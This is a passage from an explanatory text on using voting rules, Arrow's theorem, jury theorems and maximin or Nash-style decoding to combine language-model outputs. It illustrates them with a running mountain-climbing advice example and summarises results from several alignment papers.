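Exact matching works when the answer is a number, but two pieces of advice rarely match word for word. Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the match with a graded similarity score $G$. From a set of candidates $H$, it picks the one that is most similar, on average, to a set of sampled answers $E$:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y' \in H} \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{y \in E} G(y, y')$$

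The name comes from statistics, where the "risk" of a choice is its expected error. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) show that majority voting is the special case in which $G$ is 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't. They also show that the general method is equivalent to range voting, an election in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest total wins. The sampled answers in $E$ are the voters, and the members of $H$ are the candidates. The two sets can differ, and Bertsch and colleagues recommend a broad sample of voters but a narrower, better set of candidates.

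*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the winner as the most central of the sampled answers. In the climbing example, suppose the answers lie on a line from GO through GUIDE and TRAIN to STOP, with a similarity of .5 between neighbours and 0 between more distant answers. If votes are proportional to the linear pool, GUIDE scores .485, TRAIN .468, and GO and STOP .387 each. STOP, which wins under exact matching, now ties for last with GO.

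This sensible-looking compromise follows from the decision to put the answers on that line. A standard text metric might arrange them differently, since "go alone" and "don't go alone" share most of their words. Bertsch and colleagues report that the method inherits the faults of its metric. With one translation metric it favours shorter sentences, and with another it makes more errors in names and numbers. For advice, the metric would need to measure whether two answers serve the same interests, which is much harder than measuring whether they use similar words.

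### Ranked ballots

A single vote records a model's favourite answer and nothing about the others. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, asked models to rank several possible answers in each response, then combined eight responses per question. They tried three rules:

- Instant runoff repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first places until one has a majority.
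- The Borda count gives an answer $m$ points for first place out of $m$, $m-1$ for second, and so on down to 1.
- Reciprocal-rank voting gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

Average accuracy over six question-answering tests, in per cent, was:

| Model | Majority vote | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 62.5 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
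| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 60.1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 51.7 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.3 |

The three ranked rules score within about a point of each other, so choosing between them matters much less here than switching to rankings. Some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the voting, because the ranked versions used a different prompt with examples of weighing up every option before ranking them.

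On questions of value, the choice between ranked rules can matter more. The climbing models A and C have exactly opposite rankings. If they were the only two voting, Borda would give all four answers 5 points. Reciprocal-rank voting favours divisive answers over compromises because it rewards first places so heavily, so it would give GO and STOP an average of .625 and GUIDE and TRAIN only .417. With B included, A and B form a majority with identical rankings, and all three rules return GO.

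### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Wang and colleagues illustrate instant runoff with eight responses. Three rank the answers a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, a, b. Instant runoff removes b, which has the fewest first places, and c then beats a five to three. Under the Borda count, answer a wins with 17 points, against 16 for c and 15 for b.

Comparing the answers in pairs doesn't resolve the disagreement, because majorities prefer a to b (six to two), b to c (five to three) and c to a (five to three). The majority preferences form a circle even though each of the eight responses is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who studied such elections.

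Arrow's theorem shows that no ranked rule avoids every problem of this kind. It concerns rules that take one complete ranking from each of two or more voters and produce a ranking for the group. With three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a consistent group ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the group.
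- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose preferences always become the group's.

Borda, instant runoff and majority voting all violate independence. Under Borda, if all eight responses moved b to last place but kept their order of a and c, c would beat a by 21 points to 19. Under instant runoff, if all eight moved a to last place, b would win instead of c. Under majority voting, two similar answers can split a group's votes and let a third one win. Pairwise majority satisfies independence, but it can't always produce a consistent ranking, as the cycle shows. The Copeland rule, which counts pairwise wins, always produces a ranking but violates independence.

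Independence of irrelevant alternatives probably matters more for language models than for ordinary elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but here the candidates are whatever answers the models generate. A losing answer may appear among the samples on one run and not the next, and its presence can change which of the other answers wins. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to adding up probabilities, because probabilities contain more information than rankings, but this method requires some reason to treat one model's .3 as equal to another's.

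### One answer in several wordings

Different wordings of the same advice can split its vote. In the sampled climbing count, STOP has 29% of the votes. If half of those answers read "Don't go" and the other half "Stay at home", each wording has 14.5%, and GUIDE wins with 26%. Linear pooling gives a piece of advice the same total however many wordings it has, but picking the single most frequent wording removes that protection. Stock phrases such as standard refusals then have an advantage, as they do under logarithmic pooling.

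With Borda, extra wordings can have the opposite effect. Suppose the three climbing models rank only GO and STOP. GO wins, with 5 points to 4. If the options also include two clumsier wordings of STOP, which every model ranks just below the original, A and B put GO first and the three versions of STOP after it, while C puts the three versions first and GO last. GO then gets 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 points and the original STOP gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so STOP wins. Pairwise majority doesn't have this problem, because GO still beats each version of STOP by two to one.

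The obvious remedy is to group answers by meaning before counting, either with a similarity score or by asking a language model which answers mean the same thing. This works well for "Don't go" and "Stay at home", but it is harder to decide whether GO and GUIDE are two answers or two versions of "climb now". Whoever sets the grouping criterion can decide the vote. If the system groups GO and GUIDE and leaves TRAIN and STOP separate, "climb now" wins with 52% of the sampled votes. If it groups TRAIN and STOP instead, "not now" wins with 48%.

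### Finding a fact or settling a disagreement

The usual argument for majority voting comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives it in its classical form. If each of $M$ independent voters has a probability $p$ above one half of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and $M$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k} p^k (1-p)^{M-k}$$

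which approaches 1 as $M$ grows. With $p = .6$, three voters are right 65% of the time, eleven 75%, and 101 about 98%.

The same paper used a majority vote of three classifiers to identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. The classifiers were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best classifier, presumably because the classifiers tended to misclassify the same speakers.

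When there are more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, analyse $N$ independent samples in which the right answer has probability $p_1$ and each wrong answer $k$ has probability $p_k$. If the right answer is the most probable one, then

$$\Pr(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k\ge 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

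If some wrong answer $k$ is more probable, then

$$\Pr(\text{vote is right}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

If a model gives the right answer with probability .4 and each of two wrong answers with probability .3, a vote over 500 samples is right at least 94% of the time. If the right answer has probability .3 and a wrong one has .4, the vote is right at most 3% of the time, and drawing more samples makes it less accurate.

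The bound measures how reliably a vote finds the most probable answer, and its proof doesn't require that answer to be right. If each sample comes from a climbing model picked at random, the bound guarantees that STOP wins at least 20% of the time with 1,000 samples, and at least 98% of the time with 5,000. A developer can therefore expect the system to behave consistently, but the bound gives no reason to think that STOP is the right advice.

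In a jury, every member is trying to answer the same factual question, so a lone dissenter is probably mistaken. In an electorate, people want different things, so losing the vote doesn't mean being mistaken. Adding voters makes a jury more accurate, but in an electorate it only gives a more precise estimate of how many people are on each side. Majority rule in an electorate therefore needs a different justification, such as the equal treatment of voters.

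### Testing the jury approach

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use the same two words for a slightly different contrast. Their electorate is a set of models whose reputations are fixed before they answer. For a jury, they instead infer which models to trust from the pattern of agreement among the answers, without access to the correct answers.

The method assumes that each question has one true answer and that each model gives it with some fixed reliability $\pi$. It starts with a guess at the reliabilities and uses them to estimate how likely each answer is to be true. It then re-estimates each model's reliability from how often the model backed the answers that now look true, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If there are $m$ rival answers, a model's vote gets the weight

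$$w = \log\frac{\pi m}{1-\pi}$$

With four possible answers, a reliability of .7 gives a weight of 1.95 and a reliability of .4 gives .69. A reliability of .2, which is worse than guessing, gives −.29, so the model's vote counts against the answer it supports.

Rozza and colleagues tested this with nine small models on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple choice. The best single model was right on 75.0%. The right-hand column below covers questions where at least one model gave the right answer but it did not win the vote outright:

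| Method | All questions | Right answer did not win the vote |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per model | 63.0% | 6.2% |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 71.4% | 37.2% |
| Jury | 76.9% | 55.5% |

A plain vote did twelve points worse than the best model alone. Most of the improvement over the plain vote came from keeping each model's distribution over answers instead of only its top choice. Extra sampling doesn't explain this, because accuracy was 63.1% when the researchers drew the same eight samples per model but kept only the most frequent answer. Estimating reliability added another 5.5 points and worked about as well as fitting the weights to questions with known answers, which reached 76.2%.

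Each of these questions has a right answer. To see how the jury method would handle a clash of values, suppose the climbing models answer a long series of questions, and A and B always recommend one option while C recommends a more cautious one. If the method starts from equal reliabilities above one half, it will rate A and B as reliable and C as unreliable. Rozza and colleagues cap the reliabilities at .98 and .02, which with two possible answers gives A and B weights of 3.9 and C a weight of −3.9. C's support for caution would then count as evidence against caution. This is a good way to treat a thermometer that disagrees with two others, but a minority with different values would lose even its vote because it is a minority.

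The distinction doesn't settle every case. If all three models are trying to work out what this climber would want on reflection, there is arguably a fact to find, and a jury is the right comparison. If C represents the rescue volunteers, there is no such fact. Many disagreements also have a factual part, such as the risk of rockfall. A developer could have the models answer the factual questions separately, combine those answers as a jury would, and keep equal votes for the remaining choice.

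### Head-to-head comparisons

Two recent methods use pairwise comparisons instead of a simple count. *Compare to Correct* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a standard example from social choice theory. Three voters rank the options A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A. Option A has the most first places, but B beats A by four to three and C by five to two. This makes B the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in pairwise comparisons.

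Sampled reasoning gives only a final answer, not a ranking, so Hua and colleagues use confidence to fill in the rest. They compare every sample that supports one answer with every sample that supports another and record which has the higher confidence score. An answer's advantage is the share of these comparisons that it wins minus the share it loses, averaged over its rivals with more weight on the popular ones. It lies between −1 and 1. The final score is

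$$\text{score}(u) = \text{votes}(u) \times \exp(\text{advantage}(u))$$

Suppose one answer has five votes and another has three, but every sample for the second has higher confidence. The scores are $5e^{-1} = 1.8$ and $3e = 8.2$, so the second answer wins. With this formula, higher confidence can overcome a vote deficit of at most about seven to one.

The adjustment raised accuracy by about two points on average across 33 combinations of models and tests, but the gain varied a lot. For a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 28.3% to 35.3%, while for a DeepSeek model on another set it rose only from 53.3% to 53.5%.

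Hua and colleagues also tested other rules for combining the pairwise results. For their smallest InternLM2 model, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 17.9% with plain voting and 20.5% with the standard adjustment. Copeland's rule gave 20.7%, weighting all rivals equally gave 20.0%, and judging each answer by its worst contest gave 19.0%. The choice of rule therefore affects accuracy, but less than using pairwise comparisons at all. For questions of value, using confidence is a drawback, because a model habitually more confident than the others would win most of the comparisons.

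Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, propose a method called Best-of-Nash that returns a lottery. It draws $N$ answers from one model and has a separate preference model estimate, for each pair, the probability $P_{ij}$ that a randomly chosen person would prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. It then looks for the lottery $\pi$ with the best guaranteed win rate against any single answer:

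$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_i\ \sum_j \pi_j P_{ji}$$

Two players each submit an answer and try to have theirs preferred. The solution to this game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Social choice theorists call a closely related rule the maximal lottery. The equilibrium has nothing to do with Nash bargaining, apart from John Nash's name.

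In the cycle of eight rankings, a beats b with probability .75, b beats c with .625, and c beats a with .625. The equilibrium is a lottery that returns a and b a quarter of the time each and c half the time. It wins half the time against any of the three answers. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the lottery because it doesn't have to rank the answers.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always returns it. In the climbing example, with the three models as voters, that answer is GO. The Nash bargaining lottery gave STOP a 31% chance because C's utility has some influence on the result, but Best-of-Nash gives no influence to a minority that loses every contest.

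Hosseini and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of three datasets, drew 64 answers to each prompt, and had a language model compare the results with reference answers. The expected win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on summarisation, from 44.1% to 68.8% on general helpfulness, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on following instructions. These gains are measured against the base model's ordinary answers, so they include any improvement that other reasonable ways of choosing among 64 answers would also have produced. The method needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt, and they prove that its possible loss grows in proportion to the preference model's error.

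### Confidence and intensity

The best feature of giving each model one vote is that a model can't gain influence by being more confident. C has one vote whether it gives STOP a probability of .40 or .99. Under linear pooling, a model gains influence by concentrating its probability on one answer, and under logarithmic pooling, it can nearly veto an answer by giving it a tiny probability. The protection is valuable because a model's confidence depends partly on its temperature and training, not just on things that matter to people. It disappears when the system counts samples instead of models.

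For the same reason, the vote doesn't reflect how much the outcome matters to each party. A and B each give GO a probability of .38 and GUIDE .35, while C gives GUIDE eight times the probability of GO. A and B would lose almost nothing if GUIDE won, but they both vote for GO, so it wins however strongly C prefers GUIDE to GO. If A and B each moved .02 from GO to GUIDE, GUIDE would win two to one.

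In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a vote discards. Five models each labelled 474 reviews of four London restaurants ten times, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers summarised each review's labels by their average or by majority vote, then averaged over the reviews. To test stability, they repeatedly redrew the set of reviewers at random. The same restaurant stayed in first place 60.8% of the time with averages and 74.2% with majority votes.

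The higher figure measures how repeatable the choice is. It doesn't show that voting chose a better restaurant, because no correct choice exists to compare it with. Voting had reduced the reviews' scores from 171 distinct values to 5 and widened the winner's lead, without adding any information about the restaurants. When the final step also used a majority vote, all four restaurants got the same score. For one model, just rounding the averages changed the winner from The Ivy to J. Sheekey. A vote can therefore look decisive because it has dropped the detail that would show how close the options are.

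Rescaling the scores is a possible compromise. *Swiss-Knife* rescales every reward model's scores to the same spread over the current candidates, so that the model with the most variable scores doesn't dominate, and then compares the candidates in pairs. The rescaled scores still reflect how close a reward model's second-highest score is to its highest. In tests with scorers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the complete method had a balanced score of .797, compared with .750 for the best of five alternatives.

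Rescaling doesn't restore comparisons of intensity between parties, because it assumes that every party cares equally about every decision. If a system rescales the climbing models' probabilities and adds them up, GO comes first and STOP last, whereas linear pooling suggests putting STOP first. C's strong preference shrinks to the same size as A's mild one. This is fair if C is merely overconfident, but not if C is the only model that represents someone whose life is at risk.

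One vote per model is therefore easiest to defend when the stakes are similar for everyone and nobody can tell real intensity from inflated confidence. It also works better when majorities shift from one question to the next, so that a party that loses one vote can win a later one. In the climbing system, the majority doesn't shift. A and B have almost the same prompt, and whenever they agree, a developer could remove C without changing the answer.

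## Maximin decoding and the worst-off model

Maximin protects a party like C, which loses every vote, by judging each option only by how well its worst-off party does. If $u_i(y)$ is party $i$'s utility from output $y$, the rule returns

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\ \min_i\ u_i(y)$$

If we treat the climbing models' probabilities as utilities, the worst-off model gets .01 from GO, .08 from GUIDE, .14 from TRAIN and .05 from STOP, so maximin picks TRAIN. A utilitarian sum would rank TRAIN last.

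### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known argument for maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people agreeing on principles for their society's institutions behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or interests. Rawls argued that because any of them might turn out to be the worst-off person, they would judge each arrangement by how it treats whoever is worst off. He called this the difference principle.

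In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) accepted the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment he had used himself in the 1950s, but rejected maximin as the decision rule. He imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a dull one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst possible result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought that rational people behind the veil would instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average utility.

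His moral objection is that maximin gives "absolute priority" to the worst-off person, even when that person has little to gain and everyone else has a lot to lose. Suppose a doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the dose. The same thing can happen with the climbing models. If C gave GUIDE .139 instead of .08, maximin would still return TRAIN, even though GUIDE would score .13 higher under both A and B and only .001 lower under C.

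Rawls knew about such implications and accepted them. He thought that passing over the worse-off person because others would gain more treats that person only as a means. Harsanyi replied that the argument applies even more strongly to someone whose important need is passed over for another person's trivial one. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that neither man made a technical error. Rawls left probabilities out in order to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances expresses an ideal of impersonality.

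Rawls proposed his principle for institutions, which shape people's whole lives. A system that applies maximin to every reply, or every few words, makes decisions more like the doctor's, so Harsanyi's counterexamples apply more strongly to it than to Rawls's own use of the rule.

### Before and after the draw

If the system can use a lottery, the best one for the worst-off party returns GUIDE about 73% of the time and STOP 27%. Each party then has an expected utility of .268, nearly twice what TRAIN gives C. (The Nash lottery mixes the same two answers in slightly different proportions.)

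But the user gets only one answer. If the draw produces GUIDE, C gets .08, and if it produces STOP, A and B each get .05. On average, the worst-off party after the draw gets .072, about half of what TRAIN guarantees. The lottery maximises $\min_i \mathbb{E}[u_i]$, the lowest expected utility, while always returning TRAIN maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min_i u_i]$, the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) draws the same distinction for decisions about where to put a public facility.

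The utilitarian sum doesn't have this problem, because the expected total is the same whether one adds the utilities before or after averaging over the draw. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) proves this and shows how much fairness can differ before and after the draw. In one example, an allocation that is envy-free before the draw has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free afterwards.

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) discusses an argument by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that group decisions should depend on how people would fare once the uncertainty is resolved. Two lotteries may seem equally good to everyone beforehand, even though only one risks leaving somebody very badly off. Whether a chatbot should decide this way probably depends on whether the same parties are involved repeatedly. Gains and losses can average out over many low-stakes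 replies, but not for volunteers who respond to a single accident.

### Robust Multi-Objective Decoding

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies maximin as a model generates text. Its method, RMOD, uses one reference model and a separate reward model for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

Reward models score finished answers, so the first step is to train a value function $V_g$ for each objective $g$. It predicts the final score an answer will get if the reference model completes it from a given point. The researchers generate answers, score them, and train $V_g$ to predict each answer's final score from every point in that answer.

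The system writes in blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. RMOD treats the choice of each block $z$ as a game. One player chooses a policy $\pi$, which is a distribution over possible blocks. The other chooses weights $w_g$ for the objectives, which can't be negative and must add up to one:

$$\max_\pi \min_w\ \lambda \sum_g w_g\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[V_g(z)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

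The second player does best by putting all the weight on whichever objective has the lowest expected value. The first player therefore maximises that lowest value, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The strength parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the values count relative to the penalty.

The solution is the same whichever player moves first, so one can start with the policy. For fixed weights, the best policy is

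$$\pi_w(z) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp\!\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(z)\Big)$$

Substituting this into the game reduces it to minimising $\log Z(w)$ over the weights $w$. This problem is convex and has one unknown per objective. At the solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has an expected value at least as high.

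As in multi-objective decoding, RMOD's policy is a logarithmic pool, $\pi_w(z) \propto \prod_g p_g(z)^{w_g}$, where $p_g$ is the ideal policy for objective $g$ alone. But RMOD recalculates the weights for every block, shifting weight from the best-served objectives to the worst-served.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, prove a similar result for separately trained models. They measure each model's utility as $\beta$ times its log-ratio. The maximin policy is then the distribution $q$ that minimizes $\max_i \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$, its divergence from the model it is furthest from. For the climbing models, this raises C's weight from a third to about a half, and the pool becomes GO .10, GUIDE .28, TRAIN .29 and STOP .33. STOP is now the most probable answer, although maximin over single outputs selected TRAIN.

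RMOD can't evaluate every possible block, so it approximates the solution:

1. It samples $K$ blocks from the reference model, up to 16 in the experiments.
2. It starts with equal weights and adjusts them for a fixed number of steps, using the values of those blocks.
3. It keeps the block with the highest weighted value and adds it to the answer.

The last step can fail to pick the block with the best minimum. In the climbing example without a KL penalty, the worst-case weights are about .70 for autonomy and .30 for safety. Under these weights, GUIDE and STOP tie at .268, GO is just behind them, and TRAIN comes last at .196. The weights are right for a lottery between GUIDE and STOP, but RMOD uses them to pick a single block.

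Son and colleagues report that the weights stay nearly equal when $\lambda$ is low, and that one objective gets most of the weight when it is high. In practice, $\lambda$ moves the system between equal-weight decoding and serving the worst-off objective. The approximation seems to cause this pattern, because it adjusts the weights in proportion to $\lambda$, and a small $\lambda$ barely moves them from their equal starting values. In the exact game, however, a very small $\lambda$ would typically give one objective all the weight, because the policy could hardly move away from the reference model and the same objective would stay worst off.

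### How RMOD performed

The main test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1,024 prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scored each answer on both objectives. An answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the reference model's answer.

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| One model trained on RMOD's answers | 57.9% |
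| Block by block, equal weights | 57.6% |
| Best of 16 whole answers, by average reward | 57.0% |
| Best of 16 whole answers, by lower reward | 52.6% |

RMOD's advantage over equal weights is 1.5 percentage points, or about 15 prompts, and each figure has a sampling error of about the same size. This is weak evidence that adjusting the weights helps. The gain in average worst-case reward is clearer, 1.27 against 1.12, but the scores come from the reward models that RMOD's value functions learned to predict.

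Choosing whole answers by the lower reward did worse than choosing by the average, and its win rate fell from 54.2% to 52.6% when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16. Son and colleagues attribute the fall to over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, where the search finds answers that score well without being better. Maximin is especially vulnerable to this because it relies entirely on the lowest score.

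Shorter blocks improved RMOD's results up to a point. With 16 candidates per step, its worst-case reward was 1.27 for 16-token blocks and 0.80 for 256-token blocks, which are effectively whole answers. On UltraFeedback, a general five-objective dataset, the gains were largest with blocks of 16 or 32 tokens. Very short blocks may give the value functions too little text to tell the candidates apart. On this dataset, RMOD raised safety the most, while weighting the objectives equally traded away safety for gains on the others.

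The test closest to a conflict of values used ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations and the values, rights and duties that bear on them. The model commented on a situation in one sentence, and a scorer estimated how strongly the comment supported each of up to ten values, including autonomy, the right to life and compassion. RMOD consistently had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights, but both rewards fell as values were added. Some decline is unavoidable because adding a value can never raise an answer's minimum score. When the values were added in reverse order, the score with two values was lower, so some values are harder to satisfy than others.

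Finding the weights adds little time, since RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens and equal weights took 3.14. The block search is slow compared with writing one ordinary answer, which took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens. A model trained on 16,000 of RMOD's answers kept part of the gain without the search.

### Searching for one statement

Blair and Larson use maximin when a group needs a single consensus statement instead of a lottery. They score each statement by the lowest log-probability that any person's model gives it, and look for the statement with the highest score. Checking every statement is impossible, so they use two kinds of search. Beam search keeps the four best partial statements at each step, ranked by the worst-off person's score so far. Lookahead search tries every short continuation and takes the first token of the best one. This helps because a system that judges one token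 at a time may choose vague, inoffensive words and miss a phrase that starts controversially but ends well.

The measure of success is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 3 means the text is about as predictable as a series of choices among three equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the reported figure is the highest perplexity among the group's members.

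The first test covered three questions, including whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. The comparison included the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts several group statements and chooses among them by a voting procedure. Llama 3.1 wrote the statements, except for the original Habermas Machine's, and also scored them. In a second test with five questions, Gemma 2 wrote the statements and Llama scored them. GPT-4.1 also ranked the six methods on behalf of each person, and the last column gives the worst rank that anyone gave, on average:

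| Method | Llama writes and scores | Gemma writes, Llama scores | GPT-4.1's worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead search | 4.18 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 (first test) or 5 | 6.35 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 | – | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted version | 9.67 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Habermas Machine, original | 15.69 | – | – |

Beam search has a large lead in the first column, but the model that scored the statements there had also guided the search. When a different model did the scoring, beam search scored worse than generating five statements and keeping the best. The original Habermas Machine's poor score may also have little to do with fairness, since a different language model wrote its statement and Llama may assign lower probabilities to text in that model's style.

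More search didn't reliably help either. Widening the beam from four to eight partial statements raised the worst-case perplexity from 10.16 to 12.69 under Llama, and from 7.84 to 12.56 under Gemma, the model that guided the search. Blair and Larson suggest that the search drops some statements that would have ended well because it scores them before they are finished. The first test shows that search can greatly improve a chosen measure of the worst-off person's utility, but the second gives little reason to think that person would like the result better.

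### Penalising disagreement

Maximin ignores everyone except the worst-off party. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, propose a softer rule that marks an answer down when people disagree about it. If $n$ people give an answer the ratings $R_1,\dots,R_n$, its entropic value is

$$V_\beta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta R_i}\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the aversion to low ratings and is unrelated to the training penalty. $V_\beta$ approaches the average rating as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the lowest rating as $\beta$ grows. For small $\beta$, $V_\beta$ is roughly the average minus $\beta/2$ times the variance.

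Suppose three people rate one answer 9, 9 and 3, and another 6, 6 and 7. The first answer has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, the entropic values are 6.58 and 6.32, so the first answer wins. With $\beta = 1$, they are 4.09 and 6.24, so the second wins.

The DARC-ε variant returns the answer with the smallest spread among those whose entropic value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This can penalise an answer because some people rate it very highly. Ratings of 6, 6 and 9 are at least as good for everyone as 6, 6 and 6, and with $\beta = 1$ their entropic value is higher, at 6.38 compared with 6. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the variant returns the answer with three sixes.

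Human raters gave answers chosen by average reward a mean rating of 7.56, compared with 7.84 for DARC and 8.08 for DARC-ε. DARC-ε's gain rose from 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement to 1.04 on the fifth with the most. On the tenth of prompts with the worst results, DARC-ε raised the rating from 6.73 to 7.62, but this doesn't measure results for the worst-off people.

Candidate answers rarely have several human ratings each, so DARC by default rewords each answer several times and measures how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of .65 with human disagreement, or .41 after controlling for average reward and length. It can help find controversial prompts but can't identify who would lose from an answer. Part of DARC's benefit may come from avoiding answers that the reward model overrates, which would help explain why the average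 rating also rose.

DARC can also combine several reward models by applying the same formula to their scores $v_m$, with a parameter $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$. Zou and colleagues show that the result equals

$$\min_q\Big\{\sum_m q_m v_m + \frac{1}{\gamma}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{equal weights})\Big\}$$

As in RMOD, an opponent chooses the weights to make the result as bad as possible, but here it is penalized for moving away from equal weights. A small $\gamma$ gives the average score and a large $\gamma$ gives the minimum, so $\gamma$ does exactly what $\lambda$ does only approximately in RMOD.

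### Who counts as worst off

Maximin's choice depends on where each party's utility scale starts, as an example from Son and colleagues shows. When asked about the ugliest part of its body, the model with equal weights gave an answer that scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's answer scored 1.41 and 1.15, so it has the higher minimum. Adding 2 to every helpfulness score would not change which answers the helpfulness model predicts people prefer. But the minima would become 1.65 and 1.41, and maximin would select the first answer.

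Researchers usually normalise the scores to limit this problem. For UltraFeedback, Son and colleagues used each reward's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Another method rescales each reward by its minimum and maximum, which must be known in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) avoids that requirement by scoring each sample against the others in its batch, with similar results. None of these conventions measures who is worse off. Maximin selects TRAIN when the utilities are the climbing models' probabilities, but when they are log-ratios against the invented reference model, it selects STOP, the only answer whose probability training didn't lower in any of the three models.

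Under maximin, a party that is always the worst off can determine every decision. Suppose a fourth model puts 96% of its probability on buying insurance, which isn't one of the options, and gives GO .004, GUIDE .008, TRAIN .012 and STOP .016. This model is the worst off whichever option the system chooses, so maximin returns STOP because the model gives it .004 more than TRAIN, and the other three models have no influence. Wang, Gui and colleagues warn about this case, in which one reward is below all the others for every answer. If the fourth model gave all four options zero, they would tie. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) raises the same concern about both maximin and the Nash product, since one person with zero welfare makes either measure zero however well off everyone else is.

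Giving the troublesome party a lower weight might not help. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies a weighted welfare measure with an adjustable concern for the worst off. It proves that when the measure is close enough to maximin, any fixed positive weights lead to the same choice as equal weights, provided the maximin choice is unique. A developer would instead have to rescale the party's utilities or remove the party.

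Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If the safety score is too high for every answer, maximin never treats safety as the worst-off objective and gives it no weight, even when the answers are dangerous.

A less fragile option is to set a minimum, or floor, for each party and maximise total welfare among the outputs that meet every floor. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes several floors. One ensures that nobody does worse than under a random model, and another limits each party's loss to a fixed share of the most it could gain. For the original three climbing models, a floor of .05 for everyone selects STOP, a floor of .08 selects GUIDE, and a floor of .14 selects TRAIN. The developer still has to decide what each party is owed, but a party that is hard to satisfy no longer controls the choice among outputs that meet its floor.

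## Vetoes and abstention

A floor lets each party veto any output below a level that a developer has set. Multiplying the models' probabilities or taking their minimum also creates a veto, without a developer setting one, because an answer that one model gives zero probability is removed however much the others favour it. Linear pooling has no such veto.

### How a low probability becomes a veto

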